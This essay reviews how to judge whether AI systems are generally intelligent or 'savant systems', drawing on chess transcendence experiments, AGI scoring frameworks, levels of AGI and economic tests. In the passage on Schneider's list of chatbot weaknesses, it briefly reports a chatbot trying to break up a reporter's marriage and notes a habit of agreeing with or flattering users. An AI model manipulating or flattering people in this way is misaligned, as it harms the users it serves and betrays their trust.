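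Christiano also asked where a model's useful abilities come from. It might reason well because this helps it predict what people write, or because it has learned to reproduce the steps people take. He suggested comparing two requests. In one, the model predicts how a news story will turn out. In the other, it predicts what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second request produces the better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human methods of thinking. He expected each approach to be better in some ways. A good method, unlike an answer, also works on new problems, but copying one would give less reason to expect abilities far beyond those of the people who wrote the text.

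### Models that outplay their training data

Chess can test whether a predictor can surpass the people it learned from. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected that a model trained only on human games would always lose badly to Stockfish, because it would learn to play like a human. That may be true, but a model much weaker than Stockfish could still beat the players it learned from.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models did not receive the rules of chess, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move.

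The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in one position each player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that reproduces this mixture is right 40% of the time, like the players it learned from, but one that always picks the most common move is right every time, because it is in effect taking a vote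 among the players.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 cannot outscore the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Voting removes that limit only if the players make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the model will too. The researchers link the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They also found that most of the benefit came from a small share of positions, which fits Keren's finding that one well-timed engine move can change a game.

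The experiment shows that a model can surpass every one of its teachers using only ideas they already had, and Zhang and colleagues claim no more than this. The good moves were already in the data, and the model left out the blunders.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this kind of improvement skill denoising and describes two others. In skill selection, a model learns from specialists who mostly write about what they know. It might learn medicine from a doctor and law from a lawyer, and then do better than either on a test that covers both. A model could become broad this way by learning from a thousand savants. In skill generalisation, a model combines what different people know. If one person wrote that an author was born in Porto and another that Porto is in Portugal, the model can name the author's country of birth even if nobody has written it down.

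The paper leaves out skill discovery, which means acquiring abilities that none of the sources had. The Jacobian counterexample looks more like discovery, though it may have come from an unusual combination of known ideas. The counterexample also doesn't show what prediction alone can achieve, because companies train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text.

### Asking for discoveries made after a cut-off date

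One way to separate discovery from recall is to train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it for something that people discovered later. For example, a model with a cut-off of 1911 could be asked how much the Sun bends starlight that passes close to it. That year Einstein published a figure of 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915 his completed theory of general relativity roughly doubled it, to about 1.7, and observations of an eclipse in 1919 supported the larger figure. The model could have copied the 0.83 figure, but not a derivation of 1.7, unless later text had slipped into its training data.

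Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult, because a scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1980. The examiner's hindsight is another problem. An examiner who asks about starlight tells the model that starlight is worth thinking about, and realizing that was part of Einstein's achievement. If the model proposes a thousand theories, an examiner who knows the right one can pick it out, while a physicist in 1911 would have had to test them all.

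Every language model has a training cut-off date, so later discoveries provide tests of this kind without any special training. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, two days after Alpöge's announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude wrongly replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open, as one would expect from a model whose training text ended before July. An examiner could give such a model the conjecture, without internet access, and see whether it finds a counterexample.

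Asking a model to "find a counterexample" would tell it that the conjecture is false, which nobody knew for 87 years. It would be fairer to ask the model to prove or disprove each conjecture on a list that includes some that people have since proved. The examiner should fix the list in advance and publish the failures as well as the successes. A single announced success does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve, so reporting only successes could make it look more capable than it is.

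## Are today's AI systems generally intelligent, or are they savants?

The leading AI models answer questions about law and medicine, write software and help settle famous mathematical conjectures, so their abilities are clearly broader than a calculator's. But models have also made mistakes that few adults would make, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of all the kiwis. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) calls an AI with this mixture of abilities a savant system. Such a system does some things far better than any human and others worse than an ordinary adult, but it is much more general than a chess program.

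Schneider calls a system general if it combines information from different senses and subjects, and responds flexibly to goals and new situations. Dogs and octopuses do this, and when Schneider finished her paper in January 2025, she thought that the chatbots of the time did too. A savant system is therefore very different from a machine with a single savant skill, such as Stockfish. A savant system can also be generally intelligent, depending on how much its weaknesses matter.

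The strengths of chatbots that Schneider mentions include writing a ten-page paper in seconds and drawing on much of the internet to answer a question. The weaknesses she lists are invented facts, a habit of agreeing with the user, biases from the training data, and erratic behaviour, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage in February 2023. Not all of these are failures of intelligence, since an intelligent system can still flatter its users. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and most of the weaknesses on Schneider's list are tendencies. Invented facts are the clearest exception, because a system that cannot distinguish what it has learned from what it is making up lacks an ability that most adults have.

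Schneider thinks AI may never match the human pattern of abilities, because it would have to give up skills it already has and no company has a reason to remove them. Many people expect AI to reach the human level before going beyond it, but a savant system could instead improve where it is weak until it surpassed people at everything. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly predicts that the first model to reach the human median on most cognitive tasks will be far above it on many of them, because current models are already superhuman in many respects.

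### Objections to the word

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with most of Schneider's argument but explain why many autistic people dislike the word "savant". The word replaced the offensive term "idiot savant", and it still encourages people to expect every gifted autistic person to have a serious deficit as well. The paper cites Joseph Straus, who recommends treating exceptional skills as part of normal human variation instead of as one half of a medical condition.

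They prefer to call AI a "strange intelligence", one whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. This term avoids the reference to a diagnosis and makes clear that strangeness depends on the observer. But it is less useful for describing breadth, because it fits an octopus, a chess program and a chatbot, and only the chatbot can discuss tax law. Schneider's term is more informative about whether AI is generally intelligent, as long as nobody takes it for a claim about autistic people.

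A strange intelligence will make mistakes that people wouldn't. Researchers have altered pictures in ways that people can't see but that cause an image-recognition program to make serious errors. It might, for example, mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI because of one silly mistake, but it is weaker if the mistakes reveal that the system lacks an ability that thousands of ordinary tasks require. Systematic testing is needed to find out whether they do.

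### Ten abilities from human tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (October 2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They test for this by scoring an AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis and that most major IQ tests now follow.

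| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability consists of narrower ones. Reasoning, for example, includes planning a trip around fixed flights and appointments, judging what another person knows, and working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 could do the first two but not the third. Of the ten points for retrieval, six are for quickly producing ideas and words, and four are for not inventing facts. Both models scored four out of six for producing ideas and words, and zero out of four for not inventing facts.

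No ability is worth more than 10 points, so a savant skill can contribute far less than in Brown's bar graph. A pocket calculator could earn at most three points, two for arithmetic and one for calculating quickly, and would lose some of those because the arithmetic includes word problems. Even a person with perfect general knowledge and perfect memory of every kind, but no other ability, could score at most 40.

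### When a missing memory counts against a system

Peek and the memory athletes showed that an exceptional memory is not enough for general intelligence, but Hendrycks and colleagues add that an ordinary one may be needed. To test whether a system can store new memories, an examiner might mention an address in the morning and ask for it in the afternoon, or show a film one weekend and ask about the plot the next. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. An employee who forgot every instruction overnight would be of little use in most jobs, however well she reasoned during the day.

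But a person with severe amnesia can still follow an argument or solve an unfamiliar puzzle. Most people would say that she is intelligent and has a serious disability. If they are right, general intelligence does not require storing new memories, although matching a healthy adult at everything does. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a healthy adult at everything, so the zero counts heavily against GPT-5 under their definition. It counts less heavily under a definition that requires only competence across many kinds of task.

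Developers work around the gap with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model can consider a lot of text at once, so a programmer can have it read an entire project at the start of each session instead of expecting it to remember yesterday's work. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated detail. Similarly, giving a model a search engine can hide that it does not recall facts reliably.

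Finney and Howard argued in 1999 about whether to allow such aids. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, the same model becomes more intelligent under this approach when someone builds better software around it. For example, Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with the two harnesses.

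The 57% total is for GPT-5, a model from 2025. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. As a rough guess, if Astra's success at unfamiliar games earned it the three reasoning points that GPT-5 missed, and nothing else had changed, its total would be 60%. Even an outstanding result in one area therefore hardly changes the total. Astra has probably improved in other ways too, so its real score is likely to be higher.

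### Adding up an uneven profile

Equal weights keep any one strength from counting for too much, but several strengths together can still hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could score 90% overall and still be unable to store a single new memory. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. They also describe their weights as one reasonable choice among many.

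*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a range of averages, some of which give more weight to low scores than others. One takes the square root of each score (as a fraction of 10), averages the roots and squares the result, which lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to 49%. Another, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's total is zero because one of its scores is zero. The proposed measure combines the results from the whole range, so a system has to be fairly balanced to do well.

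A total score of zero for GPT-5 makes no more sense than 90% for a system with amnesia. Which average to use depends on how the abilities work together. If each task needs all ten abilities, the weakest one limits performance on every task. If one ability can often replace another, as reading notes can replace remembering, an ordinary average is more accurate.

Burnell and colleagues propose scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties, with no total score. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Examiners would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty. The researchers expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten to do well in many real situations.

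This standard is stricter than it sounds. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about the average for human mental tests, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten faculties. The other ten people don't lack general intelligence, so failing to meet the standard is only weak evidence against it, though passing is good evidence for it. No one can fully apply the standard yet. Burnell and colleagues published no scores for any model, and they say that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still largely missing.

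### Do human tests measure the same thing in a language model?

Psychologists know what usually accompanies a high test score in people, but not in language models, so a clinical test may give misleading results for a model. Reddy (2025) tried to demonstrate this experimentally in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*.

Reddy gave eight models questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and marked their 1,800 answers in two ways. The first accepted an answer only if it matched the expected wording exactly. In the second, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concluded that human tests are fundamentally unsuitable for language models.

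The experiment does not support that conclusion. In Reddy's own example, the expected answer is "Paris" and the model replies in a full sentence that Paris is the capital of France. Exact matching scores this as zero, but any human examiner would give it full marks. The disagreement shows that the marking rule was bad, not that the question measures something different in a machine.

The results are also hard to trust. The abstract reports that exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions was close to zero, and in the next sentence that every model got 100%. Under the printed instructions, the judge gives 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. This is probably a misprint, but nobody could repeat the experiment from the instructions as printed. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the highest IQ, 121, although the judge had marked it below Gemini 3 Pro on all four abilities.

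The objection is stronger than Reddy's evidence for it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a century of work on human tests makes the procedure reproducible but does not show that the questions measure the same property in a machine. Models' scores on Raven's matrices are only weakly related to their scores on standard benchmarks, which is a reason to take this objection seriously.

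Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial defence, because they test each ability directly, using mathematics problems for mathematics and pictures for vision. Correlations between abilities therefore matter less than they do for an IQ test with a few short parts. The researchers still have to assume that a handful of tasks represents each ability. They advise examiners to rephrase questions and use the best tests available, and they regard success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient.

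### Levels of performance and generality

Another approach is to rate how good a system is separately from how broad it is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed this for Google DeepMind in *Position*, under the name "Levels of AGI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled human, a competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert one the 90th and a virtuoso one the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level's standard on most tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a narrow virtuoso system.

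The comparison is with skilled adults because, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers hire people who specialise in a job, not people chosen at random. The gap between a skilled adult and the median adult can be large. For example, a system that translates Finnish badly still does it better than the median adult, who knows no Finnish.

A savant system could reach a general level, though a person with only a savant skill could not, because the word "most" allows a large minority of failures. Suppose the examiner chooses 100 tasks. One system does slightly better than the median skilled adult on 51 of them and fails the other 49 completely. Another is at the 99th percentile on 49 tasks and the 45th on the remaining 51. Read literally, the rule rates the first system as competent and the second as only emerging, though most employers would rather have the second. The result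 also depends on how the examiner counts tasks. Dividing writing into letters, reports and speeches gives a good writer three successes instead of one.

The DeepMind paper's 2025 update still placed AI at the emerging level, according to Todd. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* also described current models as not yet general enough, though both assessments came before Astra.

### Tests of conversation and work

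Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the Turing test as a test of outward familiarity, which checks whether a machine talks like us, whatever happens inside it. A calculator would fail immediately, and so might one of Block's intelligent Martians. A savant system could pass, but it would have to hide its strengths, since a judge who received a ten-page essay in four seconds would know a machine had written it. Its weaknesses might be easier to hide. A model can refer back to anything said earlier in the same conversation, so a judge could chat with it for an hour without discovering that it stores no lasting memories. The judge would learn more by returning the next day and asking what they had talked about.

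Economic tests measure what a system can accomplish. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. In a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

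Suleyman's test is the easiest of these to pass with a narrow ability. A program that only traded shares might pass it, and so might a lucky gambler, since a fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to treat $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. The iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

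The coffee test requires more breadth than it seems to, because every kitchen is different and nobody tells the robot where the cups are. Even so, passing it is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence, because a company could build a robot that only makes coffee, and a brilliant system without a body would fail, as a paralysed person would.

Nilsson's test is the best of the four for detecting savants, because it covers many jobs and most jobs combine several abilities. A bookkeeper has to calculate, but also to notice that an invoice looks odd, remember what the client said last month and explain the problem tactfully. A calculator could not do any complete job, while a savant system could do some, and the fraction it could do would show how much its weaknesses matter in practice. However, the test mixes intelligence with cost because, as Aguilera Briones points out, a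 machine may replace a worker by being cheap and easy to copy, without matching the worker's thinking. The test also ignores everything people do without pay, such as bringing up their own children. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI involves choices of this kind about which activities are valuable, even if the choices are presented as technical.

### What forecasters wait for

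Forecasts of advanced AI mostly use economic criteria as well. In a 2023 survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet changing the question moved the forecast by 69 years. Because the forecasts depend so much on wording, they are poor evidence of when either will happen.

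No savant system could meet either criterion, because "every" rules out any weakness. No person could meet them either, since nobody can do every task better than the people who specialise in it. The criteria therefore describe something well beyond general intelligence.

Another common threshold in forecasting is AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not companies use it. A machine with only one skill would fall far short. A savant system might pass if its weaknesses mattered in fewer than 10% of roles. An inability to learn on the job would probably matter in many more than that, whereas poor musical judgement would not. The threshold is therefore a sensible way to weigh weaknesses, but it is hard to check. Two observers could easily disagree about whether AI could do a teacher's job if no school has tried it.

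### One claim and six answers

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim was that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition looks at | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
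| Replacing human workers | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| DeepMind's levels | No, the systems are only "emerging" |
| The full profile of human abilities | No, there are serious gaps |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | No, the best contest entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible | No yes-or-no answer |

The claim sounds convincing because a comparison with "a well-educated adult" can mean either outperforming that adult in many subjects or matching that adult across all of them. A pupil who beats the class average in seven subjects out of ten and gets zero in the other three meets the first standard but not the second. Someone who defends the claim has evidence for the first, easier standard, but the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests the second.

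Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions alone, and says that independent raters should repeat the work. But the main finding, that the definitions disagree, doesn't depend on precise scores.

The verdict based on learning efficiency is out of date. Contest entries and the leading models have since done far better on the ARC-AGI tests, so the same definition would now give a much more favourable answer, at least for puzzles and games. More evidence can change the verdict under a fixed definition, but it can't settle which definition to choose. Aguilera Briones adds that people should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict and who decides when a system has passed.

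### The case for each verdict in late 2026

Those questions became relevant on 6 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the hardware that AI runs on, posted "AGI has arrived" after the release of Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right about that, but Forrester also criticises him because he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* and yet turned to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem closer to superintelligence.

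The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, made a better argument for Huang's conclusion than Huang did. Sloan pointed out in January that every earlier landmark in AI had a single purpose. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were the first to do an enormous variety of things that nobody had separately trained them to do, and Sloan thinks this is what "general" was always supposed to mean.

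Results since then make the argument much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that leads in software engineering, computer use, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and that scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Claude helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in July and to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. These answers were not in the training data, contrary to the sceptics' old claim that models could only repeat what was there. No one would call a person a savant for poorly remembering yesterday's conversation if she wrote good software, proved new theorems and quickly mastered games without instructions.

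Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the opposing case in a January interview with Big Technology. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He also said nobody had yet worked out a form of learning that "actually changes the model over time".

His definition is too demanding as a test of general intelligence, since no single human has all those capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this problem by asking only for the abilities of one well-educated adult. His point about learning is much stronger. People become competent at unfamiliar work mainly by doing it for months. A model that can study the rules of a game and write notes about them may still not improve at a job the way a new employee does, and benchmarks would not reveal this because almost all of them end within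 hours.

Another weakness in the evidence for breadth is that much of it comes from the companies that build the models, and they can choose which results to publish. Software, science and mathematics cover a lot of valuable work, but a computer can often check answers in these fields, which makes it easier for developers to train models for them. Success there is weaker evidence about tasks such as calming an angry customer. No one has yet published a complete profile of a late-2026 model's abilities alongside results from a representative group of adults who took the same tests.

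The leading models succeed at legal questions, programming, new mathematics and unfamiliar games. No single narrow ability could explain all of this, so they have a good deal of general intelligence in the ordinary sense. They are also savant systems in Schneider's sense, because their best abilities are far beyond any person's, while their ability to keep learning was last reported to be below an ordinary adult's. Whether they count as AGI depends mostly on how much weight a definition gives to that gap.
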